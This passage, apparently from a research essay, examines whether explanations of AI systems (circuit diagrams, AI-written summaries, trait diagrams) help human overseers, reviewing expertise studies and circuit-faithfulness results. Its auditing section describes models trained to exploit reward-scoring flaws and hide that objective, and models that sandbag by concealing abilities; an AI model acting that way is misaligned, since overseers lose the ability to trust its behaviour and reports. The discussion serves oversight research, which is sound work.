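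A later study, *Recall of Random and Distorted Chess Positions*, estimates that masters know about 50,000 chunks. It also reports that players remember a position less well if it is a mirror image of a normal one. Familiarity can explain this difference, but the number of bits can't, because the mirror image contains just as much information as the original. If the same is true of circuit diagrams, a specialist could lose some of their advantage when a diagram uses an unfamiliar layout, even if it isn't longer than usual.

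### Sorting physics problems

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook problems to eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers.

The undergraduates put problems about rotating disks in one pile and problems about blocks on slopes in another. The PhD students grouped problems that depended on the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when they looked quite different. Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, so the PhD students' classification was no more compact. The PhD students also took longer on the first sort, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates.

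In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the objects and the relevant laws varied separately. Two mentioned energy but required conservation of momentum to solve. One novice labelled both "Conservation of Energy". The novice knew the name of the principle but could not tell when it applied, and a reader who has learned the vocabulary of a circuit diagram could have the same problem.

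The division between experts and novices is less clear-cut than summaries of this work often suggest. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* reports that experts also made worse judgments when problems looked alike, and that novices could use principles under some conditions. A team that set out to repeat the 1981 study found the original design and methods of analysis unclear (*Interpreting Card-sorting data with categorization graphs*, 2011).

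Sorting circuits by their underlying principle would help someone reading about AI systems. A beginner might group the circuit that closes quotations with the one that closes brackets, since both choose punctuation for Python code. A specialist would notice that only the bracket circuit relies on an average over the whole text, and would therefore suspect that it fails on long lists.

### One sentence for two readers

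The chess results help to show why a description's length depends on its reader. There are 12 kinds of chess piece, counting both colours, and 64 squares. Naming one piece and its square therefore takes $\log_2(12 \times 64)$, or about 9.6 bits. Suppose instead that the reader knows 50,000 patterns and the writer only has to say which one is on the board. For a pattern of four pieces, the two descriptions take roughly:

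$$4 \log_2(12 \times 64) \approx 38 \text{ bits} \qquad \log_2 50{,}000 \approx 16 \text{ bits}$$

The label is less than half as long, but it is useless to a beginner who has not learned the patterns. The writer would have to spell out the four pieces and then add the label, which makes the message longer than the description alone. That extra length belongs in the term Gauderis and colleagues call $L_{\text{int}}$, which a count of a circuit's edges leaves out.

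Words work in much the same way. Here is how a specialist might describe the main step in the circuit for closing quotations:

> A layer-10 head keys on the opening quote and moves its type to the final token.

A version for someone who has never studied language models could be:

> The model processes text in small pieces, using a series of steps called layers. For each piece it stores numbers that later layers can use. Parts called attention heads copy some of these numbers from one place in the text to another. In layer 10, one attention head finds the opening quotation mark and copies a number from there to the end of the text so far. The number is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so the model can choose a matching closing mark.

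The second version is 96 words long, compared with 16 for the first. Most of the extra words explain how language models work in general, which a specialist doesn't need. A layperson who read only the first version might know every word except "token" and still not understand it, because "head", "keys" and "type" have special meanings here.

The specialist can also work out things that neither version mentions. An attention head takes a weighted average of values from different places, so if the code had several marks resembling the start of a quotation, their values might blend and lead the model to choose the wrong closing mark. The layperson cannot predict this, even after reading six times as much. This case fits Wilkenfeld's account of understanding well, since the specialist generates more information from a shorter text.

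Experts may also struggle to judge which terms need explaining. *The Curse of Knowledge When Predicting Others' Knowledge* (2023) reports experiments in which people who studied a set of facts became worse at estimating what novices knew. Making them rely less on their own knowledge did not improve their estimates, apparently because they lacked good clues about what other people know. Advice to "imagine you are a beginner" might therefore do little to help an interpretability researcher write a summary. Asking a few beginners to read it would give the researcher better clues about what beginners know.

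### Guidance that stops helping

Research on teaching suggests that extra explanation can get in the way of experts, so writers may not be able to include it for everyone without harm. *The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) reviews teaching methods meant to help learners by reducing the strain on working memory. Some methods that worked very well for beginners stopped working for more experienced learners, or held them back.

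The usual explanation is that guidance gives beginners a structure they don't yet have. Experienced learners already have one, so they must spend effort matching the guidance to what they know. In many studies the reversal is only partial, meaning the method clearly affects one group but has no detectable effect on the other.

*One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a post on the education blog Learning & the Brain, describes how Tetzlaff and colleagues combined the results of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students who knew little about a subject learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with a lot of support than with a little, enough to move an average student to about the 69th percentile. Students who knew a lot learned more with less support.

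Most teaching experiments measure what students have learned, but an overseer reading about an AI system may only want to make one decision. Readers who need less support may also want more information. A specialist may want fewer definitions and more detail about the circuit, while a beginner needs the reverse. Cutting both definitions and detail would then suit neither of them.

### Overconfidence among experts

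Knowing more does not always make people better at judging what they know. Gaviria and Corredor describe a 2016 study by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil, who found that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming. The graduates did not overestimate their ability to explain everyday topics, such as how WiFi or birth control works.

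The illusion of explanatory depth can be strongest in areas where people have some training. Gaviria and Corredor think people judge their knowledge partly by what they believe they ought to know. They cite other research in which people overestimated their knowledge of a topic after hearing that it belonged to their area of expertise. Graduates may also remember having once understood something without noticing how much they have forgotten.

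An interpretability researcher who reads a colleague's diagram is in a similar position. Their training helps them interpret it, but they may feel they should understand it and be reluctant to conclude that they don't. Nobody seems to have measured this with circuits, but researchers have found overconfidence among technical users of other kinds of explanation.

Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI. According to Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, both groups placed unwarranted faith in numerical explanations and found uses for explanations that the designers had not intended. Background does seem to affect how people see explanations. A case study in *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) suggested that people with technical knowledge of computing differed from others in how understandable they found an explanation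 and how much confidence it gave them. These differences do not show that experts are better protected against error.

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues reported that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much and misused them. Few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Data scientists are the intended users of many of these tools, so a lack of technical training probably doesn't explain this. They may have recognised the general look of a chart and assumed they could read it, much as the physics novice recognised the word "energy".

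People can be experts in the subject of a decision without being experts in AI. A loan officer, for example, may know a lot about lending and nothing about neural networks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. All participants first received guidelines and examples. A language model then suggested answers, 80 per cent of which were right. In some conditions, it also highlighted parts of the praise or gave written reasons.

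| | Tutors | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with the AI's answer | 70.3% | 74.2% |
| Accuracy with the answer and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% |
| Errors on cases the AI got wrong, without AI | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors on those cases with the AI's answer | 66.0% | 75.5% |
| Errors on those cases with the answer and written reasons | 75.0% | 79.7% |

The tutors were less likely than the public to accept the AI's wrong answers, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Both groups would have scored 80 per cent by accepting every suggestion. Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Neither kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy, and each added about five seconds per case.

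The tutors' results are weak evidence that expertise makes people worse at using AI. The tutors were 22 years old on average and, without the AI, were no more accurate than the public. They may have had the confidence of experts without being any better at this task. A study of experts who clearly outperform beginners could easily have different results.

### AI-written summaries for beginners

If beginners need more words, a language model could supply them. Truss and colleagues tested this idea with 128 people, none of whom had a doctorate. Participants saw seven charts that explained AI predictions, such as a heatmap of a faulty circuit board and a ranking of the facts that affect credit risk. They saw each chart once alone and once beside an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

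With the written explanations, participants' average rating of their own understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were larger for people who seldom used tools for explaining AI, as we would expect from expertise reversal. But frequent users seem to have started with higher ratings, which left them less room to improve.

The researchers did not test whether participants understood the charts, so these results show only how well participants felt they understood them and how much trust they reported. The explanation for the circuit board also said that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82 to 93 per cent, because the researchers had asked the language model to include such improvements where it could. That figure may have increased people's trust in the prediction, regardless of what they thought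 of the heatmap.

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, did test comprehension, and with material closer to a minimal circuit. ELIA is a website that presents three analyses of a language model with seven billion parameters:

- A heatmap shows which words in a prompt influenced the answer.
- A map places the prompt among types of task, such as translation or naming capital cities.
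- A circuit graph traces how active items from a learned dictionary influence one another from layer to layer.

A second AI model examines each chart and writes a summary. For "The capital of France is", the summary of the circuit describes items in early layers that respond to country names and capitals, and items in later layers that respond to geographical references.

Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the site for about an hour each. They answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis, so the scores below cover other analyses as well as circuits.

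| Experience with language models | Average score | Average questions missed, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Intermediate | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Expert | 1.00 | 0 |

Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score, and concluded that the system reduced barriers for people with less experience. Even the novices got nearly everything right, which is encouraging, but the scores don't show that the summaries closed a gap between novices and experts.

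The correlation was 0.30, which is not especially small. With 18 people, the usual approximation gives a range of about −0.2 to 0.7 for the true value. If the true value were 0.30, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, because an expert who understood the circuit deeply and a novice who had picked out the right phrase from the summary could both score nine out of nine.

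The study reports no comparison group that saw the charts without the summaries, so the students might have scored just as well from the charts alone. They often relied on the facilitator for context, which could also have raised their scores. All of them studied computer science, so they were novices in a narrower sense than a loan officer or a member of parliament would be.

Beginners would also find it hard to notice when a summary was wrong or empty. ELIA checks the summaries automatically, and between 96 and 98 per cent of their claims about circuits passed. The AI model that wrote the summaries also checked their less concrete claims. It accepted a claim that early layers handle the basic elements of the text partly because this is "a well-established general principle". A claim can therefore pass without giving any information about the particular circuit on the screen. A beginner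 would probably take such a claim as a finding, though a specialist might recognise it as a textbook generality.

The interviews give some support to smaller diagrams. The main circuit graph overwhelmed many students, while students praised a view that showed only part of the network as "very clear". The researchers did not report separate scores for the two views, so this shows only which one students liked. Students also asked for pop-up definitions and for a level of detail that adapts to the user, which would let a beginner open the 96-word version of a sentence while a specialist reads the 16-word one.

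## What a minimal circuit leaves out

A reader can understand every part of a circuit diagram and still be wrong about the model, because the diagram shows only the parts the researchers kept. A part that matters only in rare cases, such as when the model makes a mistake, hardly affects a circuit's score on a task, so a search for a minimal circuit can easily drop it.

### The indirect-object task

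In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people. One example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object (the person receiving something). John is the subject and appears twice. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences.

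They found that 26 attention heads do most of the work. Three main groups of heads correspond to three steps that a person could follow:

1. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-Inhibition Heads (the S stands for subject) steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name Mover Heads copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence, where it becomes the answer.

The other heads complicate this account. Two Negative Name Movers lower the score of the right name, perhaps so that the model is less confident when it is wrong. Eight Backup Name Movers mostly start copying the name when researchers ablate the regular ones. Wang and colleagues left the model's layers of neurons intact, and the model could not do the task when they ablated all of these layers except the first. They reported that the circuit failed their hardest tests, so they did not present it as complete.

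### The mistakes that circuits miss

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested this circuit and three others, first on sentences the model had completed correctly and separately on sentences it had got wrong. Software had found the other three by estimating which edges the model could do without. The researchers defined a circuit's error agreement as the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduces exactly. The table gives the results under mean ablation.

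| How the circuit was found | Size | Matched the model's correct answers | Matched the model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, which tries removing edges in turn | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning, which learns a switch for each edge | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG, which estimates each edge's effect | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |

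There are only two names to choose from, so when the hand-made circuit fails to reproduce one of the model's errors, it must give the right answer. It corrects about 85 per cent of the errors this way, while tossing a coin would correct half. The circuit is a good account of how to do the task, but the model does it slightly differently and sometimes gets it wrong.

All three methods compared the circuit's output with the model's, including on sentences the model got wrong, but those made up only about 1 per cent of the examples. When Zhang and colleagues gave these errors half the weight in an ACDC search, average agreement on them rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, while agreement on the sentences the model got right fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

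An overall agreement score hides the problem. Suppose the model makes 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, and a circuit matches 99 per cent of its correct answers and 15 per cent of its errors. The circuit then agrees with the model on

$$\frac{0.99 \times 25{,}775 + 0.15 \times 225}{26{,}000} \approx \frac{25{,}517 + 34}{26{,}000} \approx 98.3\%$$

of prompts. The one-line explanation "the model always picks the right name" would do even better. It agrees with the model on all 25,775 correct answers, or 99.1 per cent of prompts, and is wrong about every error.

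An overseer mostly wants to know when and why a system fails. But when the model gives the wrong name, the hand-made circuit usually gives the right one, so it can't explain the error. A measure of description length would at least include the length needed to describe each of these exceptions.

### Restoring the missing parts

Zhang and colleagues then looked for omitted heads that would bring the errors back. They chose 63 additions, each a particular head at a particular position in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts.

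| | Hand-made circuit | With 63 additions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers matched, out of 25,775 | 25,605 (99.3%) | 25,499 (98.9%) |
| Errors matched, out of 225 | 32 (14.2%) | 169 (75.1%) |
| Overall agreement | 98.6% | 98.7% |

The longer circuit matched 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so overall agreement barely changed even though error agreement was five times as high. Randomly adding similar sets of heads raised error agreement to between 17 and 41 per cent, so the particular heads chosen accounted for much of the gain. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name raised error agreement to only 20 per cent.

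The additions also helped to explain the model's errors. In one sentence, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and "Courtney gave a bone to". The model chooses Courtney instead of the right answer, Sara. The three-step account gives the object, here the bone, no role. But when the researchers replaced the information from the object with information from the word "snack", the longer circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly matched errors. Information about the object had altered the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, so the Name Movers copied the wrong name.

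Five heads in the first layer contributed in another way. They changed how the model represents the right name, which made the name harder for later heads to retrieve. Restoring this effect alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. Someone who knows about these influences can look for other objects that cause mistakes, although the study did not establish what about a bone misleads the model.

This extra information makes the explanation longer, since the circuit grows from 26 parts to 89. On a further 5,200 prompts, it also lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point the researchers had meant to allow.

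### How general the gap is

The gap was smaller on most other tasks. In one, a small model had to name the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. A hand-made circuit of eight attention heads matched 77.1 per cent of the model's correct answers and 35.8 per cent of its errors. But a circuit with 500 edges matched a larger share of the errors (69.4 per cent) than of the correct answers (65.6 per cent). On hard multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges in Google's Gemma-2 matched 80.3 per cent of the model's correct answers and 54.4 per cent of its errors.

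Some of the difference may come from confidence. A model often makes mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small disturbance can then change which one it chooses. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that the model had chosen by equally narrow margins. For one circuit in Meta's Llama-3.1, this restriction lowered agreement on correct answers to the science questions from 80.0 to 46.7 per cent, below the 54.9 per cent for errors. On the indirect-object task, the hand-made circuit still matched 94.9 per cent of correct answers but only 14.8 per cent of errors, so narrow margins can't explain the gap there.

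The results also depend on the type of ablation. Under resample ablation, the hand-made circuit matched 40.6 per cent of errors, but its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2 per cent. The detailed study of missing heads covers only this circuit, so other circuits may fail to match errors for different reasons.

A poor faithfulness score on a single input does not always mean a large difference in behaviour. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that extremely bad scores on single inputs can result from how researchers normalise the score. Error agreement avoids this problem because it compares only the answers chosen.

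Better search methods may not be enough to close the gap. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of same-sized circuits found by software on four tasks. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better score on a standard faithfulness measure was worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on new prompts.

They blame ablation, which gives the remaining parts inputs they would not receive in the intact model. A circuit can then score well because it handles those inputs. Restoring some of the model's own signals reversed the wrong choice in 96 of 100 selected cases. Their measure of behaviour also relied on resample ablation, so it isn't a fully independent standard. But if the score ranks the wrong circuit higher, a more thorough search will only be more likely to find that circuit.

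### Circuits small enough to test completely

One reply is that researchers can test a small circuit exhaustively, which is impossible for a large one. Senthil Kumar (2026) points out in *Circuit Condensation* that a circuit with 13 edges has $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets and 78 pairs of edges, so a computer can try them all. The 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit have about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues tested only samples of them. A circuit with 400 edges has more than $10^{120}$ subsets, too many to test.

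Senthil Kumar's method, published in August 2026, makes circuits smaller by retraining the model. Each round has three steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges by their estimated importance and remove the weakest, starting with 30 per cent of them.
2. Train a small set of added weights so that the remaining circuit reproduces the original model's output.
3. Keep the cut if accuracy on the task and performance on ordinary text stay within set limits. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

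On four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those from the strongest published method for unchanged models in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Nineteen of the condensed circuits were small enough for Senthil Kumar to test every subset. Eleven of these were minimal in the strict sense that no smaller subset of the circuit met the tolerance. In the worst of the other eight, three of the 12 edges would have been enough.

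The condensed circuits also predicted the original model's errors better than circuits of the same size from the original model in 10 of 11 cases. Senthil Kumar ranked inputs by how strongly a circuit preferred one answer and checked whether the model's errors tended to occur where that preference was weak. Each score below is the chance that the preference is weaker for a randomly chosen error than for a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. In the tasks shown, the model either continued a repeated sequence or matched a verb to its subject.

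| Task and model | Condensed circuit | Equally large circuit, unchanged model | Larger circuit, unchanged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.898 (104 edges) | 0.690 | 0.907 (600 edges) |
| Repetition, Gemma-3-1B | 0.690 (3 edges) | 0.586 | 0.807 (600 edges) |
| Verbs, Gemma-3-4B | 0.823 (180 edges) | 0.675 | 0.981 (2,000 edges) |
| Median of all 11 cases | 0.894 | 0.645 | 0.981 |

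This is good evidence that a small circuit can be useful for anticipating failures. It doesn't settle the dispute with Zhang and colleagues, though. None of the 11 cases involved the indirect-object task, because the models made too few errors on it to score. Warning that an answer may be wrong is also easier than reproducing the particular wrong answer and showing how it arose.

The larger circuits gave better warning of errors in all 11 cases, although in four of them the larger circuit was the whole network. A condensed circuit is therefore more informative for a given number of edges, but a reader who can follow more edges may still learn more about errors from a larger circuit.

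### What retraining does to the claim

A circuit from an unchanged model is supposed to show how that model does a task, whereas a condensed circuit shows how a slightly different model does it. The condensed circuit gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5 per cent of test examples, and it mostly used edges that already ranked highly in the original. But agreement could be high overall and still poor on errors, and using the same edges does not guarantee the same computation once the weights have changed.

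Results on the indirect-object task suggest that retraining may also simplify the mechanism. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had named, and left out three of the eight backups. Senthil Kumar then altered the signal that steers the Name Movers away from the repeated name. The condensed circuit's answer changed as the published account predicts in 93.0 per cent of cases, compared with 64.5 per cent for the unmodified model. The circuit's smaller size could explain some of this gap. Still, the published account fits the condensed circuit better than it fits the model that the circuit is meant to explain.

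A company could avoid the mismatch by using the retrained model, though that model would perform somewhat worse. Its perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose by a median of 9 per cent. An overseer who must judge a model already in use cannot make that switch, and would need to check how far the explanation of the retrained model applies to the original.

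### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers choose a simplified description by how well it works on a particular set of inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such descriptions still hold on other inputs. They first trained small language models on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one still open.

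In one study, researchers built a simplified stand-in for a model by reducing the numbers that determine which tokens an attention head draws on, keeping only the strongest patterns in a sample of training strings. With just four of 32 dimensions left, the stand-in made nearly the same predictions as the original on arrangements of brackets like those in training. On new arrangements, the original still closed almost every bracket correctly, but the stand-in often gave a different answer. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details that the model needed.

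Someone who studied only the stand-in would have thought the model less capable than it was. Another simplification made the head attend to a single bracket instead of several, and this version did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. Simplified descriptions can therefore hide a model's failures or suggest failures it doesn't have.

The researchers found a similar problem in models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. The stand-ins matched these models less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the program. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so not every unfamiliar input makes the match worse. The models were small, and the experiments simplified one component at a time and left the rest of the network in place, so the results are only indirect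 evidence about minimal circuits.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing features such as the grammar or the number of people mentioned. They found a separate circuit for each version, then tested each circuit on another version of the same task.

| Result for a pair of versions | Number of pairs |
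|---|---|
| Both circuits worked on the other version | 43 |
| Only one did | 86 |
| Neither did | 7 |

Sometimes a small change to the question was enough to make a circuit much less faithful. In one task, the model was given a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a particular box contained. A circuit found in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B using questions about the first object had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

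A high score doesn't show that a circuit describes a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes and searched for one circuit that handled both. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as separate circuits for each task. But the separate addition circuit failed completely on boxes, and the separate box circuit scored only 0.12 on addition. The combined circuit had apparently joined two mechanisms. A reader who saw it as one diagram could easily look for a single explanation of the whole circuit.

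One proposal is to group inputs that the model seems to process in similar ways before looking for circuits. This would replace one diagram with several, each covering fewer inputs. The reader would have more to learn, but would know that the model does not always work the same way.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even on a fixed set of inputs, the smallest circuit found may be one of many that would work. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges across both.

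Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges switched off. When the researchers switched off either circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to about 46 per cent, roughly chance. Both circuits therefore pass the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, and there is no reason to prefer one of them as the explanation.

The researchers went on to find 20 such circuits, with less and less in common. They also found one with only three edges. When they forbade any one of those edges, they could still find another circuit that performed well. A reader would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model depends on those three edges, even though the circuit looks like an ideal compressed explanation.

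*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) showed in small networks that several circuits can reproduce a network's behaviour without errors, and that a single circuit can have more than one valid interpretation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but argues that circuits with different parts may carry out the same computation. If so, a reader could learn the right general method from any of these circuits, but not which parts to change.

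The choice of circuit may matter most when a model is less confident. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found more alternative circuits behind a model's less confident answers than behind its confident ones. Models also tend to make more mistakes when they are less confident, so the answers an overseer most wants to understand may be the ones with the most competing explanations.

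In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) measured how much an analyst's reasonable choices can change the explanation. He varied seven settings, such as the type of ablation and the method for scoring circuits, using only options from published software. All the circuits were for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. A fixed program summarised each circuit for an overseer in a short statement of whether the behaviour took place in early, middle or late layers and how many components it involved.

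Of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41.1 per cent) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28.5 per cent) in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of their edges.

Some of this disagreement arose only because the circuits had different numbers of components. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only where they placed the behaviour, 27.1 per cent of pairs disagreed, against 38.2 per cent for random circuits, so the real ones do contain information. The circuits scored 0.015 on a standard measure of functional agreement, where 0 means chance agreement, so they did not seem to be different versions of one mechanism. The study covers only one task and one old, small model, but this is the task that circuit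 researchers know best.

### Certified circuits

In *Certified Circuits* (February 2026), Anani, Lorenz and colleagues proposed a way to make circuits more stable. They run any circuit-finding method many times, randomly deleting some of the example inputs each time, and count how often it selects each component. A component that nearly always appears goes into the certified circuit, and one that almost never appears stays out. If the runs disagree too much, they make no decision about the component and leave it out.

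The result comes with a guarantee that these decisions would stay the same, with 99.9 per cent confidence, after a limited number of changes to the original examples. A change can be an addition, a removal or a replacement. The number of changes covered is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

where $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree, $p$ is the chance of deleting each example, and the brackets mean rounding down. The default settings for images are $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, which give 1.17 before rounding, so the guarantee covers one change. Covering five changes with the same $\tau$ would mean deleting about 89 per cent of the examples in each run. That is practical only with a large set of examples, and with enough of them the researchers could cover up to 59 changes.

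Certified circuits were often smaller as well as more stable. On the indirect-object task, a certified circuit chose the right name every time using 12.9 per cent of the model's edges, while the ordinary method needed 30 per cent to do the same. A smaller circuit can therefore be more stable, at least when the extra parts of the larger one depend on which examples the researchers happened to use.

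But the guarantee covers only changes to the examples. In Mahale's study, giving every analyst the same random sample of prompts reduced disagreement only from 73.2 to 73.1 per cent, while giving them the same score to use reduced it to 59.4 per cent. Two analysts could each certify a circuit and still disagree because they used different scores. Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake certified explanations for complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

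Certification may also remove parts that an overseer needs to know about. In an image-recognition model, the ordinary circuit for crocodiles included a part that responded to birds, and the certified circuit left it out. The certified circuit better describes what a crocodile looks like, but if the full model sometimes relies on birds to recognise crocodiles, an auditor would want to find that weakness.

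A certified circuit can behave very differently from the full model. On a set of especially difficult photographs, the model labelled 7 per cent correctly, while the certified circuits, each tested only on pictures of its own class, labelled 94 per cent correctly. On average, the circuits were therefore right and the model wrong on at least 87 per cent of the photographs. Anani and colleagues count this as better generalisation, but a circuit that labels a photograph correctly can't explain the model's error on it.

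## Whether explanations of AI systems improve oversight decisions

People who oversee an AI system read explanations of it to help them make decisions. A loan officer can accept a model's refusal of an applicant or investigate it. The bank's managers can restrict the model to small loans, stop using it or have engineers fix it. An explanation improves an oversight decision only if people decide better with it than without it. Researchers call that improvement uplift.

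Measuring uplift requires a comparison group and cases where the researchers know the right answer. The comparison can also reveal harm. For example, people who saw the apartment model's formula were worse at correcting its large mistakes. Researchers can easily check whether a student passed a course, but they can't look up whether a language model has a hidden goal. They therefore usually train a model to have a particular fault and then see whether an auditor finds it.

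### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This audit is one of the main pieces of evidence that looking inside a model helps people oversee it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites it because teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data.

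The successful teams had the tools but could also search the data, which might reveal the objective to someone who never looked inside the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. With only four teams, the result could also be due to chance. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without the data.

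Marks and colleagues also used methods that don't require access to the model's internals. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply, which can bring out things it conceals when it answers as the assistant. The audit is good evidence that people with broad access can uncover a concealed objective, but because of these other methods, it doesn't measure how much the internal tools contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with teams that had the data but not the tools.

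Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report a second blind audit in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The auditors could not reliably tell models that concealed their abilities from ordinary ones, and they found the internal evidence hard to trust.

### A diagram of a chatbot's traits

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, gave members of the public a much simpler view of a model's internals. On the website they built, people write instructions for a chatbot and then see a diagram of its likely traits.

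To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers had a small Meta language model answer questions under instructions to be compassionate, and again under instructions to be detached. Subtracting the model's average internal activity in the second case from its average in the first gave a direction $\mathbf{b}$ that stands for empathy. The score for a new chatbot is then

$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{b}}{\lVert \mathbf{b} \rVert}$$

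where $\mathbf{a}$ is the model's activity at the last token of the user's instructions. A positive score means that the activity points towards empathy, and a negative score means that it points away. Eight such directions gave scores for 16 traits, such as honest and its opposite, sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear). The diagram shows each trait as a wedge that gets longer as the score rises, so it compresses a great deal of internal activity into something a person can take in at a glance.

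Eighty people each designed a chatbot to give emotional support. They had ten minutes to chat with it and could revise its instructions as often as they liked. Forty-two of them saw the diagram.

| Average per person | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 9.13 | 8.19 |
| How far the chatbot was what they wanted, out of 7 | 5.97 | 6.21 |
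| Trust in the chatbot, out of 7 | 5.13 | 5.60 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant. The two groups ended up with chatbots that had similar traits, and they were about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. Yet people who saw the diagram rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to use it again at 6.05.

The diagram did give participants new information. Before seeing it, they had predicted their chatbot's traits, and on average they were wrong about 11 of the 15 that the researchers could analyse. They expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed. One participant noticed that the diagram showed honesty as a low priority although the instructions included it, and the chatbot then presented false information. Overall, though, people with the diagram revised their instructions no more than people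 without it.

The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since most people were happy with their chatbots anyway. The evidence on trust is also limited, because it was the only significant result among ten comparisons of questionnaire answers. If the diagram had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The group with the diagram had also reported slightly more trust before seeing it, and the change in trust did not clearly differ between the two groups.

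If the diagram did raise trust, it is unclear whether that trust was warranted. The score for making things up was only loosely related to how strongly the test instructions called for that behaviour. Karny and colleagues also did not ask people to predict the traits again after seeing the diagram, so the study can't show whether the diagram improved their understanding.

### Written reasons and wrong predictions

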